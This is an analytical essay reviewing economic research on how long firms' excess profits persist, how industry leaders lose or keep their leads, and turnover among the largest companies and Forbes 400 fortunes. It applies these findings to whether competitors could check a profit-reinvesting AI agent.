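An acquisitive agent that reinvests its profits would compete indefinitely, unlike firms in a patent race, which ends when someone wins. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked whether the leader or the laggard works harder in a continuing rivalry between two firms. They found that the industry tends to move toward whichever position gives the two firms the larger combined payoff.

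This is the comparison behind pre-emption, applied to a gap between two firms that both stay in business. Suppose they earn 4 each when level, and 9 and 1 when one is ahead. The leader would lose 5 if the laggard caught up, but the laggard would gain only 3, so the leader has more reason to invest. If they earn 6 each when level, and 8 and 2 when one is ahead, the leader would lose 2 and the laggard would gain 4, so the laggard has more reason to invest and the gap tends to close.

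If tacit collusion raises the two firms' profits from 4 to 5 each when they are level, and a leader and laggard still earn 9 and 1, the leader could lose 4 by being caught and the laggard could gain 4 by catching up. Collusion therefore weakens the tendency toward a single leader, but it does so by preserving both firms' excess returns.

The size of the gap also depends on how much of it a laggard can close with one innovation. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) modeled industries of two firms in which a laggard must catch up before it can compete for the lead. But they assumed that one innovation closes the entire gap, however many steps ahead the leader is.

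The size of the lead depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that, on average, the leader advances one step a year and the laggard succeeds once every two years. If each success closes the whole gap, the leader's lead averages three steps, not counting periods when the firms are level. If each success recovers only one step, the gap widens by half a step a year and reaches about ten steps after 20 years. In one illustration by Aghion and colleagues, each step cuts unit costs by 12%. At that rate, a three-step lead puts the leader's costs 32% below its rival's, and a ten-step lead puts them 72% below.

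In their model, a leader also gains less from each further step ahead, so it has less reason to keep extending its lead. If the two firms' products are perfect substitutes and each step cuts costs by 12%, the first step ahead brings a profit equal to 12% of industry sales. The sixth step adds about 6 percentage points and the eleventh about 3.

In the model, a laggard can also draw level by imitating the leader, without doing its own research. If imitation is very easy, innovating brings no reward and growth falls to zero. But Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because it puts more firms level with a rival, and level firms spend the most on research. Faster copying reduces the gain from each advantage, but in this model that loss is partly offset because a leader that rivals have just copied has a stronger reason to seek its next advantage.

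### Learning by doing and data feedback

A firm can also get better at something by doing it more often, which economists call learning by doing. Its sales then both bring in money and reduce its future costs. If the cost per unit falls by 20% each time a firm doubles its total output to date, a leader that has made 4,000 units has a unit cost 36% lower than a rival that has made 1,000.

The leader's 36% cost advantage shrinks to 7% if the two firms split the next 20,000 sales equally, and grows to 64% if the leader makes them all. It stays at 36% if the leader makes four fifths of them, which was its share of past sales. The cost gap therefore grows only if the leader's share of new sales exceeds its share of past sales. A rival that understands this may sell below cost to gain experience, but the leader can do the same, and the firm with more to gain from the next sale can justify the deeper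 price cut.

However, any steady leak of experience between the firms limits this kind of advantage, although the limit is high when the leak is small. If half of what each firm learns also reaches the other, the leader's costs can never be more than 20% below its rival's, even if the leader makes every sale from then on. If only a tenth leaks, the limit is 52%.

In human industries, rivals learn a company's methods partly from employees who leave it. Gilbert describes how researchers left Bell Laboratories for Shockley Semiconductor, then left Shockley to found Fairchild, and then left Fairchild to start Intel and other companies. Among several hundred companies started with venture capital between 1986 and 1999, Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein found 70 with managers who had worked at IBM and 60 with managers from AT&T. An AI agent has no staff who can resign and take its methods to a competitor,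 so its rivals would need another way to learn them.

The same arithmetic applies to a company whose AI system improves with use. Customers' requests provide data that improves the service, which attracts more customers and so brings in more data. If the benefit depends on total data as costs depended on total output, the lead grows only while the company's share of new data exceeds its share of the data collected so far. Rivals can narrow the lead if they can buy similar data or learn from the leading system's outputs. They can also catch up if the benefit of more data eventually levels off, provided they can afford to keep operating until then.

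### When copying does not pay

Rivals may be able to copy an invention and still decide not to. Gilbert gives the example of a drastic process invention with no patent, where any two firms that had it would compete the price down to cost. Once one firm has the process, a second would pay for its own research and earn nothing from it. Rivals expect this, so none of them invests, and the first inventor keeps its monopoly.

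If competition would be milder, more firms can afford to copy. Dasgupta and Stiglitz modeled an industry in which each firm that wants the new process has to pay the same research cost K. Firms invest until their profits only just cover it, which gives

n² = S/(εK)

where n is the number of firms with the process, S is the industry's total sales, and ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. With sales of 100 and ε = 2, five firms can recover a research cost of 2 each, but only two can recover a cost of 12.5. Expensive copying therefore leaves a permanent excess return over production costs, though not over the full cost including research. A firm that gets the process more cheaply than the others keeps the difference, which belongs to f, the lasting part of its excess return.

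### The conditions together

| | Lead tends to shrink | Lead tends to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | leaks to rivals | stays private |
| Returns to more experience | diminish | increase |
| Catching up | one success can close the gap | rivals must recover every step |
| Discovery | uncertain, with many able rivals | the bigger spender reliably wins |
| Combined profits | higher when firms are level | higher with one leader |
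| Ways into the market | too many to block | few enough for the leader to buy or block |

An industry can meet some conditions in each column, and the models don't show which ones matter most when they conflict. They also leave out some reasons why real leaders fall behind. Canon and Nikon threatened established makers of chip-production equipment because the new technology relied on optics, which camera companies knew better. Gilbert also cites Polaroid's failure to adapt to digital photography. Commitments to existing skills and ways of working can hold a company back even when it has strong financial reasons to change. An AI agent that could quickly acquire new skills might be less vulnerable to this.

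Intense price competition lowers the excess return that firms earn today, but it can make the leader more willing to pay for the next improvement. Boone found that when firms compete aggressively, the most efficient firm values a new process most and would outbid the others for it. When competition is weak, the least efficient firm values it most, so research helps laggards catch up or overtake. Gilbert points out that firms tend to compete aggressively when their costs and products are similar. A leader that pulls far enough ahead may therefore weaken the competition that made it the highest bidder, giving the laggard more reason to invest.

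## How fast and how far high company profits fade

In models of contests and industry rivalry, much depends on the speed of copying, but modelers assume that speed instead of measuring it. Company accounts provide a rough measure. Economists have followed thousands of firms, some for fifty years, to see whether unusually high profits fall back toward the average.

The standard test uses one equation. Let π(t) be a firm's profit rate in year t, expressed as a deviation from the norm, which is usually the average or median rate among companies. Then

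π(t) = α + λπ(t − 1) + error

The coefficient λ is the fraction of last year's deviation that carries over into this year, so it equals 1 − k, where k is the erosion rate. Without shocks, the firm's profit settles at f = α/(1 − λ), the lasting part, where this year's profit equals last year's.

A firm whose excess profits fade faster at first can still keep more of them in the long run. Suppose two firms both start 10 points above the norm. The first has λ = 0.8 and α = 0, so it is still 3.3 points above the norm after five years, but its advantage eventually fades to zero. The second has λ = 0.3 and α = 2.8, so it drops to 5.8 points within a year and then settles permanently at about 4 points.

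Economists sometimes confuse how fast high profits fade with how far they fade. *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns* (Gschwandtner and Hauser, 2016) treats Fama and French's erosion rate of 38% as matching a British finding that around 60% of companies have long-run profits that never return to the norm. But the 38% is a speed, and we can't infer from it how many companies keep a gap forever.

### How fast profits fade

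Fama and French worked with returns on assets. Their sample averaged 2,304 American firms a year from 1964 to 1995, according to LeCompte, in *Classic Research*. They used a partial-adjustment model, which first predicts what each firm should earn from other information about it, then measures how much of the gap between actual and predicted profit closes in the following year:

change in profit = k × (expected profit − current profit)

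At the estimated rate of 38% a year, half of the gap between a firm's profit and its expected profit closes in about a year and a half, and 9% is left after five years. Each firm has its own expected profit, which may itself be above the norm, so the 38% is an estimate of k but not of f.

Fama and French also found that profitability returns to average faster when it is below average, and when it is far from average in either direction. The 38% rate combines struggling firms with successful ones, so the rate for high profits alone is probably somewhat lower. Very high profits should still fade faster than modestly high ones, as we would expect if they attract more rivals.

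In a threshold model, the cost of entry keeps rivals from responding to small excess returns. If they respond only to excess returns above 2 points, erosion stops there, and f is 2 points even though no company has blocked its rivals from entering.

Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner (2008), in *Explaining the persistence of profits*, let λ change from year to year with conditions in the firm and its industry. In data on 156 large American companies from 1950 to 1999, they found that profits lasted longer in concentrated industries but, to their surprise, were less persistent at firms with a large market share. In their simulations, assuming a fixed λ when the true one changed made estimates of how strongly an industry characteristic affects persistence vary more than 200 times as much as direct estimates did.

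Researchers disagree even about whether large deviations from average profitability fade faster than small ones at long-lived companies. In *Exploiting ergodicity in forecasts of corporate profitability*, Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2019) studied 465 American companies that were listed in 1980 and still existed in 2016. In their model, the pull toward the average is equally strong at any distance, so a high profit rate tends to fall by a fixed number of percentage points a year. The model forecast profits better than the usual autoregressive equations and Fama and French's model, especially several years ahead.

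That matters little for a small edge but a lot for a large one. The table shows the final advantage ratio when no part of the edge lasts. The fixed fall of 2.4 points is illustrative and gives a 10-point edge the same ceiling as erosion at 38%. The last column is a simplified version of Fama and French's pattern.

| Starting excess return | Falls by 38% a year | Falls by 2.4 points a year | Falls by 60% a year above 10 points, 38% otherwise |
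|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 10 points | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 20 points | 1.69 | 2.5 | 1.51 |
| 40 points | 2.9 | 34 | 2.1 |

An AI agent with an exceptional edge would belong in the bottom row, where company accounts provide the least evidence. In the distribution that Mundt and his co-authors fit to long-lived firms, fewer than one annual observation in a thousand is 40 points or more above the average.

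### Where profits settle

The economist Dennis Mueller started the research on persistent profits in 1977. His 1986 study found that about half of a temporary deviation in profit disappeared within a year (an average λ of 0.49). Later studies of Japan, Britain, India, Turkey and other countries also found that some differences in profit last.

Most of these studies covered about twenty years, so one could object that competition needed more time. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the “Very” Long Run*, covered up to fifty years. She started with the 500 largest American manufacturers of 1950 and analysed 85 that survived to 1999 and 72 that did not. She measured after-tax profit divided by total assets, relative to the median for the whole economy. If the median firm earned 4.5%, a firm 47% above the median earned 6.6%.

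She sorted the firms into thirds by their average profit over the first three years, then estimated where each group would settle.

| Starting group | Survivors | Firms that exited |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | from 47% above the norm to 35% above | from 45% above to 9% above |
| Middle third | from 5% above to 9% above | from 5% below to 19% below |
| Bottom third | from 30% below to 14% below | from 37% below to 41% below |

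The most profitable survivors lost only a quarter of their initial advantage, while the most profitable of the firms that later exited lost four fifths. Erosion was also quick, with λ averaging 0.34 for survivors and about 0.2 for exiters. Most of the eventual loss therefore happened within a couple of years, and the remaining advantage persisted.

Gschwandtner found long-run profits significantly above the norm for 22 survivors and nine exiters. At the significance level she used, chance alone would produce about two in each set. The result does not depend on one choice of firms or years. Seven samples drawn from the 500 largest American companies of 1950 cover survivors, new entrants, disappearing firms and four periods of about twenty years. In every sample, at least 22.86% of firms had profits that settled above or below the norm.

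The equation has no settling level when λ equals 1, so Gschwandtner had to drop firms whose profits showed no clear tendency to return to any level. This removed about 40% of the survivors she tested and most of the exiters. Such selection tends to make k look high. But the test often fails to detect reversion in a short series, and she reports that results for all 187 survivors with complete data differed little.

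The choice of method also changes how many firms appear to have converged. *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run* (Cable and Gschwandtner, 2004) compares two methods on the same 156 companies. Under the standard equation, 46.8% had not converged to the norm, compared with nearly 70% under a more flexible method that separates each firm's long-run trend from cycles and short-lived shocks. The proportion significantly above the norm was 25% under the standard equation and 35% under the flexible method. The standard equation projects where a firm's profits are heading, while the flexible method estimates where their trend stood in 1999, so a firm that the flexible method places above the norm may still have been on its way down. The flexible method predicted held-out years better for 100 of the 156 firms, although neither method predicted them well.

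The norm may be too high. Mueller argued that if average profits include some monopoly profit, the competitive rate is below the average. In that case, f is understated for every firm.

Company accounts give little support to the idea that lasting high returns are compensation for risk, which would mean they were not excess returns. Gschwandtner found that among surviving firms, those with the highest long-run profits tended to have the least variable profits, though the link was weak and disappeared once she controlled for industry characteristics. Mueller also found that the profits of persistently successful companies moved less with the business cycle than those of the average firm.

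### Do all long-lived firms end up the same?

Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković reach almost the opposite conclusion about f. Their *Gibrat's Law Redux* (2016) argued that a single random process describes profits at all surviving companies, whatever their size or industry. Their *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability* (2020) tested this claim on 5,266 listed American firms, of which 498, under a tenth, were present throughout 1980 to 2012. Those 498 held 72% of total assets on average.

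If the same process drives every firm's profits, one firm's record over many years should look like the spread of all firms in a single year. The typical survivor earned 9.5% on its assets before interest and tax, with an average deviation of 5.8 percentage points. When each firm's record was compared with each year's spread, only 34 of the 498 firms differed significantly in more than 30 of the 33 years. At the 5% significance level, chance would account for about 25.

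I don't think this test is precise enough to establish that f is zero for any company that lasts long enough, which is what the result implies at face value. By a rough calculation, because profits carry over at 62% a year, 33 years of data contain about as much information as eight independent observations. Given how much profits vary, the average profit of a single firm then has a standard error of about 3 points. The test would often fail to distinguish a company that permanently earned 3 points above the norm from an ordinary one, yet a lasting 3-point advantage compounds to a ratio of 4.5 over 50 years.

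Part of the uniformity may also come from which firms survive. Of the nine firms that deviated most clearly, one that earned persistently little later filed for bankruptcy, and another, St. Jude Medical, which earned persistently more than average, was acquired in 2017 by Abbott Laboratories. Mundt and colleagues treat such exits as the market eliminating deviations. But the takeover transferred St. Jude's high profits to Abbott rather than eroding them through competition, and St. Jude's shareholders received a price that presumably reflected those profits.

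Their results for younger firms are closer to Gschwandtner's. Among companies with 10 to 17 years of data, the larger and more productive ones earned more. These differences were weaker among companies with longer records and largely vanished among those with 26 years or more. An agent that has just gained an edge would have a long time to compound it before reaching that last group.

### Luck and accounting can look like competition

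Profits can return to the average even if no rival does anything. Suppose each firm has a permanent advantage or disadvantage, plus some fresh luck every year. Firms with high profits this year have, on average, both an advantage and good luck, and next year their luck will on average be ordinary. If luck accounts for 38% of the variance in measured profits, a group that is 10 points above average this year will be about 6.2 points above it next year. An erosion rate k of 38% would produce the same drop, although the true k here is zero.

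A second year of data helps separate the two explanations, because the group stays at 6.2 points if the fall was only luck but drops to 3.8 if erosion continues. Mundt and colleagues report that the correlation between a firm's profits in different years keeps weakening the further apart the years are, roughly as it would under steady reversion. Luck that lasts a single year therefore can't be the whole explanation.

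Longer spells of luck are harder to rule out. If the silver price stays high for three years and then drops, a mining company's profits rise and fall with it, even if nobody opens a new mine. Profits from such luck fade as gradually as profits from an advantage that rivals copy, so company accounts alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. This pushes estimates of k above the rate at which rivals erode high profits. Over several decades the luck mostly averages out, so it distorts estimates of f less.

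Short data series also make estimates of λ too low. By a standard approximation, an estimate from T years of data falls short of the true λ by about (1 + 3λ)/T. If the true value were 0.38 for every company, fifty years of data would give about 0.34 and fifteen years about 0.24. This gap is close to the one between Gschwandtner's survivors and exiters, so the exiters' profits may not have faded faster. Gschwandtner and Hauser found an average λ of 0.35 in ten-year windows for 1,860 firms. The same correction would raise that to about 0.64 and lower the erosion rate to 36%, almost the same as Fama and French's. The approximation is crude for such short windows, but it suggests that the two estimates are closer than they seem.

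One-off accounting items also create reversion. Suppose a firm with assets of 100 earns 8 a year and then writes off a failed factory worth 20. Its reported profit falls sharply for a year and then recovers, with no change in competition. Its return ends up higher than before, at 10% instead of 8%, because it now earns 8 on recorded assets of 80. A write-off can therefore inflate both k and f.

According to LeCompte's summary, Fama and French found that large changes in earnings reversed faster than small ones, and falls reversed faster than rises, which hints that unusual gains and charges affect how fast profits fade. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner used a profit measure that includes special items, which cover many such gains and charges. *Modeling Market Expectations of Profitability Mean Reversion* excludes accruals, which record income or costs before the cash moves, as a typical example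 of earnings that don't help forecast future profits.

### Missing firms and missing assets

Companies leave the data when they fail, and this affects both numbers. Among firms with very low profits, those that recover stay in the sample while many of the others disappear, so recovery looks faster than it was. At the top, studying only survivors overstates f, because no one can know in advance which high-profit firms will survive. If we combine Gschwandtner's two top groups, weighted by the number of firms, their average profit falls from 46% above the norm to 23% above, so half of the advantage lasts, compared with three quarters among survivors alone.

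This correction is incomplete because her exiters all had at least ten years of data, which leaves out firms that failed sooner. It also treats all exits alike. Bankruptcy and liquidation account for only about 8% of the exits of listed companies, according to research that Mundt and colleagues cite, and most of the others are changes of ownership. Gschwandtner notes that acquired companies are usually about as profitable as the rest, or more so.

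Unrecorded assets are a problem even if every firm stays in the sample. Accounting rules generally treat research, advertising and much software development as yearly costs, so the assets this spending creates may never appear in a company's accounts. Suppose a firm earns 12 a year on assets worth 150, a return of 8%. If its accounts leave out 50 of those assets, its measured return is 12%. The extra 4 points come only from the omission, so they will not fade. Someone who mistook them for f would predict a ratio of 7.4 after 50 years, when the true ratio is 1.

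The bias can also affect k, because a permanent gap of this kind looks like very slow erosion in a model where every firm returns to the same norm.

Adding the missing assets can produce the opposite error, making returns look too low. Suppose a company buys a brand for a price that reflects years of expected monopoly profit. The brand goes into the accounts at that price, so the buyer's return looks normal, although customers still pay as much as before. The purchase removes the excess return for the buyer, who has paid for it in advance, but not for the seller, who has received it as a lump sum and can reinvest it.

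### Whether high profits last longer than they did

Competition appears to have become stronger up to the end of the twentieth century. Mueller found more evidence of competition in 1964–84 than in 1950–72. Gschwandtner's average λ for survivors is 0.34, lower than Mueller's 0.49, and she attributes the difference to tougher competition after 1970, when the American economy became more open to imports. The comparison is loose because the studies cover overlapping years and different firms.

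The argument that competition has weakened since 1980 rests mainly on profits and markups, the amounts by which prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. Jan De Loecker and colleagues analysed all listed American firms from 1955 onward and argued that markups and profits had risen since 1980. The think tank ITIF (2020) objects that intangible capital would also raise measured profits, because accounts understate its cost. It cites evidence that the largest and fastest-growing firms in an industry invest the most in intangibles and increase that investment the fastest.

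Davis and de Souza found that the most profitable American companies' returns on tangible capital rose sharply after 1980, but found no such rise after counting financial and intangible assets as well. This is good evidence that the increase in measured returns overstates any increase in f. It doesn't show that competition is working well, since some of those intangible assets may be valuable because they keep rivals out.

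More recent work examines which companies earn the profits. Davis, Sollaci and Traina (2023) found that profit rates at listed American firms have fallen since 1980. The San Francisco Fed's *Why Are Overall Profits Outpacing Financing Costs?* (2024) estimates that listed companies' cost of capital has fallen by more than a third since the 1980s, and that their profits have declined with it. Economy-wide corporate profits rose substantially over the same period, which implies that privately held companies earned the increase. The Fed attributes this to those companies gaining market power or taking more risk. If they gained market power, studies of profit persistence would largely miss it because they rely on listed firms.

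None of this directly measures how long high profits last. Profits are higher but less persistent in an industry where each leader earns 20% for three years than in one where a single leader earns 12% for thirty. More direct evidence suggests that persistence has changed little. In both recent and earlier decades, about 30% of American firms in the top fifth left it within five years, though fewer new firms have entered since 2000.

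The spread of profits among long-lived companies has been stable too. If erosion had slowed while shocks stayed the same size, the spread would have widened. A fall in k from 38% to 25%, for example, would have widened it by about a fifth. In Mundt and colleagues' 2019 data, the average deviation was 5.7 points in 1980–99 and 5.5 points in 1991–2010. Smaller shocks could have hidden a slowdown, and the data end in 2010. I think k has probably not changed much for large listed firms, but the evidence on f depends too much on how intangibles are treated to settle whether it has changed.

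### The estimates in the formula

To use Gschwandtner's results in the formula for the log advantage, fT + (e0 − f)/k, we have to convert her percentages into points of return. The median firm in Gschwandtner and Hauser's sample earned about 4.5% on its assets after tax. If we take that as the norm, a firm 47% above it has an excess return of 2.1 points, much smaller than the 10-point edges in the earlier examples.

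The table gives the advantage ratio after 50 years for a 2.1-point edge and a 10-point edge. The right-hand column assumes that the same fraction of a larger edge would last, which no study here has established.

| Estimate used | Share of the edge that lasts | k | 2.1-point edge | 10-point edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fama and French's speed, with full erosion | 0% | 0.38 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| Gschwandtner's top exiters | 20% | 0.78 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
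| Both top groups combined | 50% | 0.70 | 1.7 | 13 |
| Gschwandtner's top survivors | 74% | 0.64 | 2.2 | 43 |

The rows with the fastest erosion don't have the lowest ratios. Doubling k in the third row would reduce the 50-year ratio for a 10-point edge only from 13 to about 12.6, whereas halving f, the lasting part, would reduce it to about 3.9. The result depends almost entirely on f, which economists have estimated least reliably.

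The high ratios measure what a company earns on what it already owns, and its next factory or product may earn much less. Two of the exceptions among Mundt and colleagues' survivors, Texas Pacific Land and Great Northern Iron, were trusts largely sheltered from competition, with profit margins almost ten times the average. Their businesses couldn't be scaled up, so neither could compound its profits at a rate close to those ratios.

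## Turnover among the largest firms and the richest people

Rankings by size show how large a company becomes and how long it stays large, which its profit per dollar of assets does not. If an advantage could compound without limit, the same few companies and families should stay at the top for generations, and mostly they don't. We need to know why the names changed and how much the new ones hold before we can count this turnover as evidence that rivals weaken the leaders.

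### What a ranking can show

Suppose an industry has sales of 100 a year. In 2000 its three largest firms, A, B and C, sell 20, 15 and 10, or 45% of the total. By 2020, D, E and F have replaced them and sell 35, 20 and 15. Turnover among the top three is 100%, yet their share of sales has risen from 45% to 70%, so the industry is more concentrated. If instead A, B and C keep their places while their combined sales fall to 30, turnover is zero and concentration falls by a third.

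Mergers complicate the count further. Suppose A buys B in 2001, so that A now has 35% of sales and C still has 10%. D, with 8%, moves into third place without winning any customers from its rivals. One of the top three names has changed, and the top three's combined share has risen from 45% to 53%. A reader who sees only the names can't tell this from a year in which D overtook B by competing with it.

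A company or a family can also leave a ranking while it is growing, if the others on the list grow faster.

### The largest companies

In *Marshall's 'trees' and the global 'forest'*, Hannah tracked the world's 100 largest industrial firms of 1912 until 1995. Most declined or disappeared. American firms were slightly more likely to disappear than German or British ones, but otherwise the three countries' firms performed similarly. A few did very well. Burmah, through its descendant BP, and Procter & Gamble grew to eight or nine times their original size, measured by inflation-adjusted share prices.

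That is growth of only about 2.6% a year over 83 years. Even the outstanding survivors of 1912 grew far more slowly than a company that reinvests an excess return of several points. This is partly because share prices leave out dividends. Companies pay much of their profit to shareholders, who spend it or invest it elsewhere, so a company's size is a poor measure of what its owners earned. An AI agent that kept all its profits would grow faster than a company that earned the same return but paid dividends.

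Like the firms missing from the profit studies, most companies that leave the stock market have changed owners rather than failed, so a company that disappears has not necessarily lost to its rivals. When one large company buys another, the acquired company drops out of the ranking and the buyer grows.

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, collected a century of data on the sizes of American businesses and found that the largest firms' share had risen persistently. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, Ma's business school, the top 1% of companies held 70% of business assets in the 1930s and 90% more recently, while the share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. By subtraction, the share of the next 0.9% fell from 23% to 2%.

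Percentages like these call for caution because the number of firms in the top 0.1% depends on how many companies exist. It is 100 firms in an economy with 100,000 companies and 1,000 in an economy with a million. If people register many more small companies, the top group includes more firms and its share rises, even if no large company has grown. However, Kwon and colleagues report that their results hold under different measurement methods and in different historical sources.

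Hannah's giants and the American top 0.1% are different groups, but together they resemble the example of firms A to F. Over roughly the same century, most individual leaders declined or disappeared, while leading firms as a class came to hold much more. One possible reason, which Karl Marx suggested over 150 years ago, is that technical progress increases economies of scale. Rivals can then replace a particular large firm only by becoming just as large.

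### The Forbes 400

Since 1982, *Forbes* magazine has published a yearly list of the 400 richest Americans. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) used it to argue that great fortunes fade quickly. Only 34 of the original 400 people were on the list in 2014. Many had died, since the average member in 1982 was 62, so Arnott and colleagues also counted relatives. Of the 297 original families, 69 (23%) still had someone on the list.

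Those 69 families held 39% of the list's total wealth in 2014. Arnott and colleagues repeated the calculation for every starting year and found that the families on the list in any given year owned less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later. Newcomers took over about 3% of the total each year. Arnott and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the older families lost 3% of their money each year.

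Turnover on the list depends heavily on the entry requirement, which rose 20-fold from $75 million in 1982 to $1.52 billion in 2014, or 9.9% a year. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the original families' wealth grew about sixfold on average. A family with $200 million in 1982 that matched this average would have had $1.2 billion in 2014, too little to stay on the list.

Their subtitle, *The Rich Get Poorer*, is hard to reconcile with a sixfold gain. Their figures imply that American GDP per person rose about 3.8-fold over the same years, so the average original fortune grew faster than the average income. The estimate of the fortunes' growth is rough because it doesn't track families after they leave the list.

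Older fortunes seem to have shrunk relative to GDP per person. Arnott and colleagues took the ten richest families on lists from 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968 and estimated how fast their relative wealth fell until each family dropped off the lists. The average declines ranged from 5.3% to 8.7% a year, which would halve a fortune's relative value in 8 to 13 years. But a family's money counts only while some individual member is rich enough to appear on a list. The Rockefellers had 13 places on the 1982 list and one in 2014, which belonged to David Rockefeller, then worth about $3 billion. The estimate that the family has lost 97% of its relative wealth since 1918 counts only his fortune, not whatever the other heirs still own.

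The Waltons, the heirs to Walmart, illustrate the same problem. Fix (2023) observes that none of them was in the top ten individually, but their combined $190 billion would have put them second. Turnover in first place has been slow. Fix counts only six people who ranked as the richest American between 1983 and 2023.

*The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) tracks all 1,488 people who appeared on the Forbes 400 between 1982 and 2013 to see which members dropped off. Over that time the proportion who had inherited wealth fell from 58% to 33%, and the average age of a fortune fell from 97 years to 48. So new money did replace old money, as Arnott and colleagues say. But among people with similar wealth, age and line of business, heirs were about 40% less likely than self-made members to drop off the list.

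Heirs were also more likely to slide down the list, losing about three places a year relative to self-made members, who more often jumped far up the list or dropped off it entirely. This could be because a founder's fortune usually depends on one company, which may double in value or collapse, while heirs often own a wider mix of assets whose total value swings less. Korom and colleagues instead credit rich families' ability to keep control of corporations and get sophisticated financial advice, though their statistical model measures neither. *Forbes* reporters also find it harder to spot diversified inherited fortunes than shares in a well-known company, so the heirs on the list may be atypical.

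The two studies are compatible. Newcomers have replaced most of the original families on the list, but heirs who are on it tend to stay longer than newcomers do.

Korom and colleagues' data also indicate that the core of the list turns over more slowly than the yearly changes suggest. They recorded 1,523 departures in 12,792 person-years, or about 12% a year. If everyone faced the same 12% risk, only about seven of the original 400 people would have appeared on all of the first 33 lists, but Arnott and colleagues counted 24. Nearly a fifth of members left the list, returned, and left again. Much of the turnover happens close to the cutoff, where small changes in wealth move people on and off.

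### Concentration rose while turnover fell

In *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, Fernholz and Hagler (2024) measured turnover and concentration in the same data. They grouped parents, spouses and children into dynasties so that an inheritance would not count as a departure from the list. For example, they treated the Jobs dynasty as continuing when Steve Jobs died in 2011 and his widow took his place.

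The 50 richest dynasties held about 35% of the wealth in the *Forbes* data in 1985 and almost 55% in 2020. Turnover fell over the same period. The correlation between dynasties' ranks in one year and their ranks five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, and fewer new dynasties entered the top 50 and top 100. Fernholz and Hagler mention that the data probably became more accurate, which would by itself reduce false changes in rank.

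Their percentages are shares of the list's own wealth. Zheng (2019), in *Wealth Shares in the Long Run*, found that the whole list's share of American household wealth rose from 0.9% in 1986 to 2.8% in 2018. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the 50 richest dynasties' share of household wealth rose from roughly 0.3% to roughly 1.5%.

Zheng followed families after they left the list to find out whether that larger share came from the same families compounding their wealth or from new families joining the list. Zheng found some of the missing fortunes in *Forbes*'s lists of dropouts and of the world's billionaires, and estimated the rest by adjusting each family's last known wealth by the change in the value of its homes.

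The wealth of families on the list by 1986 grew by 6.3% a year up to 2018, compared with 5.7% for household wealth as a whole. These families alone would have raised the list's share from 0.9% to 1.1%. Newer families account for over 80% of the rise. In the compounding formula, a lead of 0.6 points a year for 32 years gives a log advantage of 0.19 and a ratio of 1.21. During a historic rise in share prices, the richest families of 1986 therefore pulled ahead of the country as a whole by only about a fifth.

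The weak point is the use of house prices to estimate wealth. A ruined family that keeps its house will look richer than it is, and a family that doubles its shareholdings without moving will look poorer. But the conclusion would change only if the old families' wealth had grown much faster than Zheng estimates. To account for the whole rise, it would have had to outgrow total wealth by about 3.5 percentage points a year, rather than the estimated 0.6.

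Zheng also found that newer entrants' wealth grew faster than older entrants'. The wealth of a group that had joined five years earlier grew about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly. At that pace, a lead of one percentage point in yearly growth would take 25 years to disappear, much longer than excess profits typically last in company accounts. But these growth rates are measured after spending, taxes and gifts, so competition may have little to do with the slowdown.

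Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, found a more even split. Since 1983, the wealth share of the richest 400 had grown by 1.9% a year because existing members' wealth grew faster than the economy, and by another 2.3% a year because newcomers displaced some of them. Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, accounted separately for deaths and population growth and again attributed half of the recent rise to people entering and leaving the top.

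Gomez and Zheng disagree mostly because they classify newcomers' later growth differently. Suppose a founder joins the list in 1995 and her fortune grows quickly for the next ten years. Gomez counts her arrival as displacement and her later growth as growth of existing members. Zheng, who starts from the families of 1986, counts all of it as newcomers' wealth. When Zheng chained together one-year growth rates, as Gomez does, the two parts were roughly equal for the period since 1982. Zheng's approach of following a fixed group is better suited to asking whether one agent can keep compounding.

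### How luck alone raises the top share

Gomez's main contribution is to explain why concentration can rise even if the people at the top earn no more than anyone else. For example, five people own 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, so the top three hold 27 of the total 40. A year later, those three own 10, 12 and 5, which is still 27, and the other two own 9 and 4, which is still 13. Neither group has gained on average, but the three richest people now own 12, 10 and 9, or 31 in total. The top three's share has risen from 68% to 78% because someone with good luck replaced someone with bad luck.

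Gomez derives the general formula for a top group that is a fixed fraction of the population:

yearly growth of the top share = μ + ½(ζ − 1)ν²

Here μ is the average growth of top fortunes minus the growth of total wealth, and ν is the standard deviation of individual fortunes' yearly growth, excluding movements they all share. The tail index, ζ, measures how quickly fortunes become rarer as they get larger, so a lower value means more inequality. At ζ = 1.5, fortunes above $4 billion are an eighth as common as fortunes above $1 billion.

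Gomez measured ν at about 27% a year and ζ at about 1.5. With those values the second term is 1.8% a year, close to the 2.3% he observed. If top fortunes grew at the same average rate as total wealth, the top share would still rise by 1.8% a year. For the share to stay level, top fortunes would have to grow an average of 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than total wealth. The rise slows as inequality grows, because ζ approaches 1 and the second term shrinks toward zero.

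This matters for the argument that rivals would contain acquisitive agents. An edge that fades completely still leaves its owner richer. If different agents keep finding such edges at unpredictable times, ν is large even though no agent has a lasting excess return. The share held by whichever agents are on top then keeps growing, and rapid turnover at the top is part of this process.

The same formula helps explain why turnover has fallen. Gomez found that the contribution of displacement dropped from 3.2% a year in the 1980s to 1.5% in the 2010s. He attributes half of the drop to smaller swings in individual fortunes (ν fell from 28% to 23%) and half to wider gaps between the rich (ζ fell from 1.8 to 1.4).

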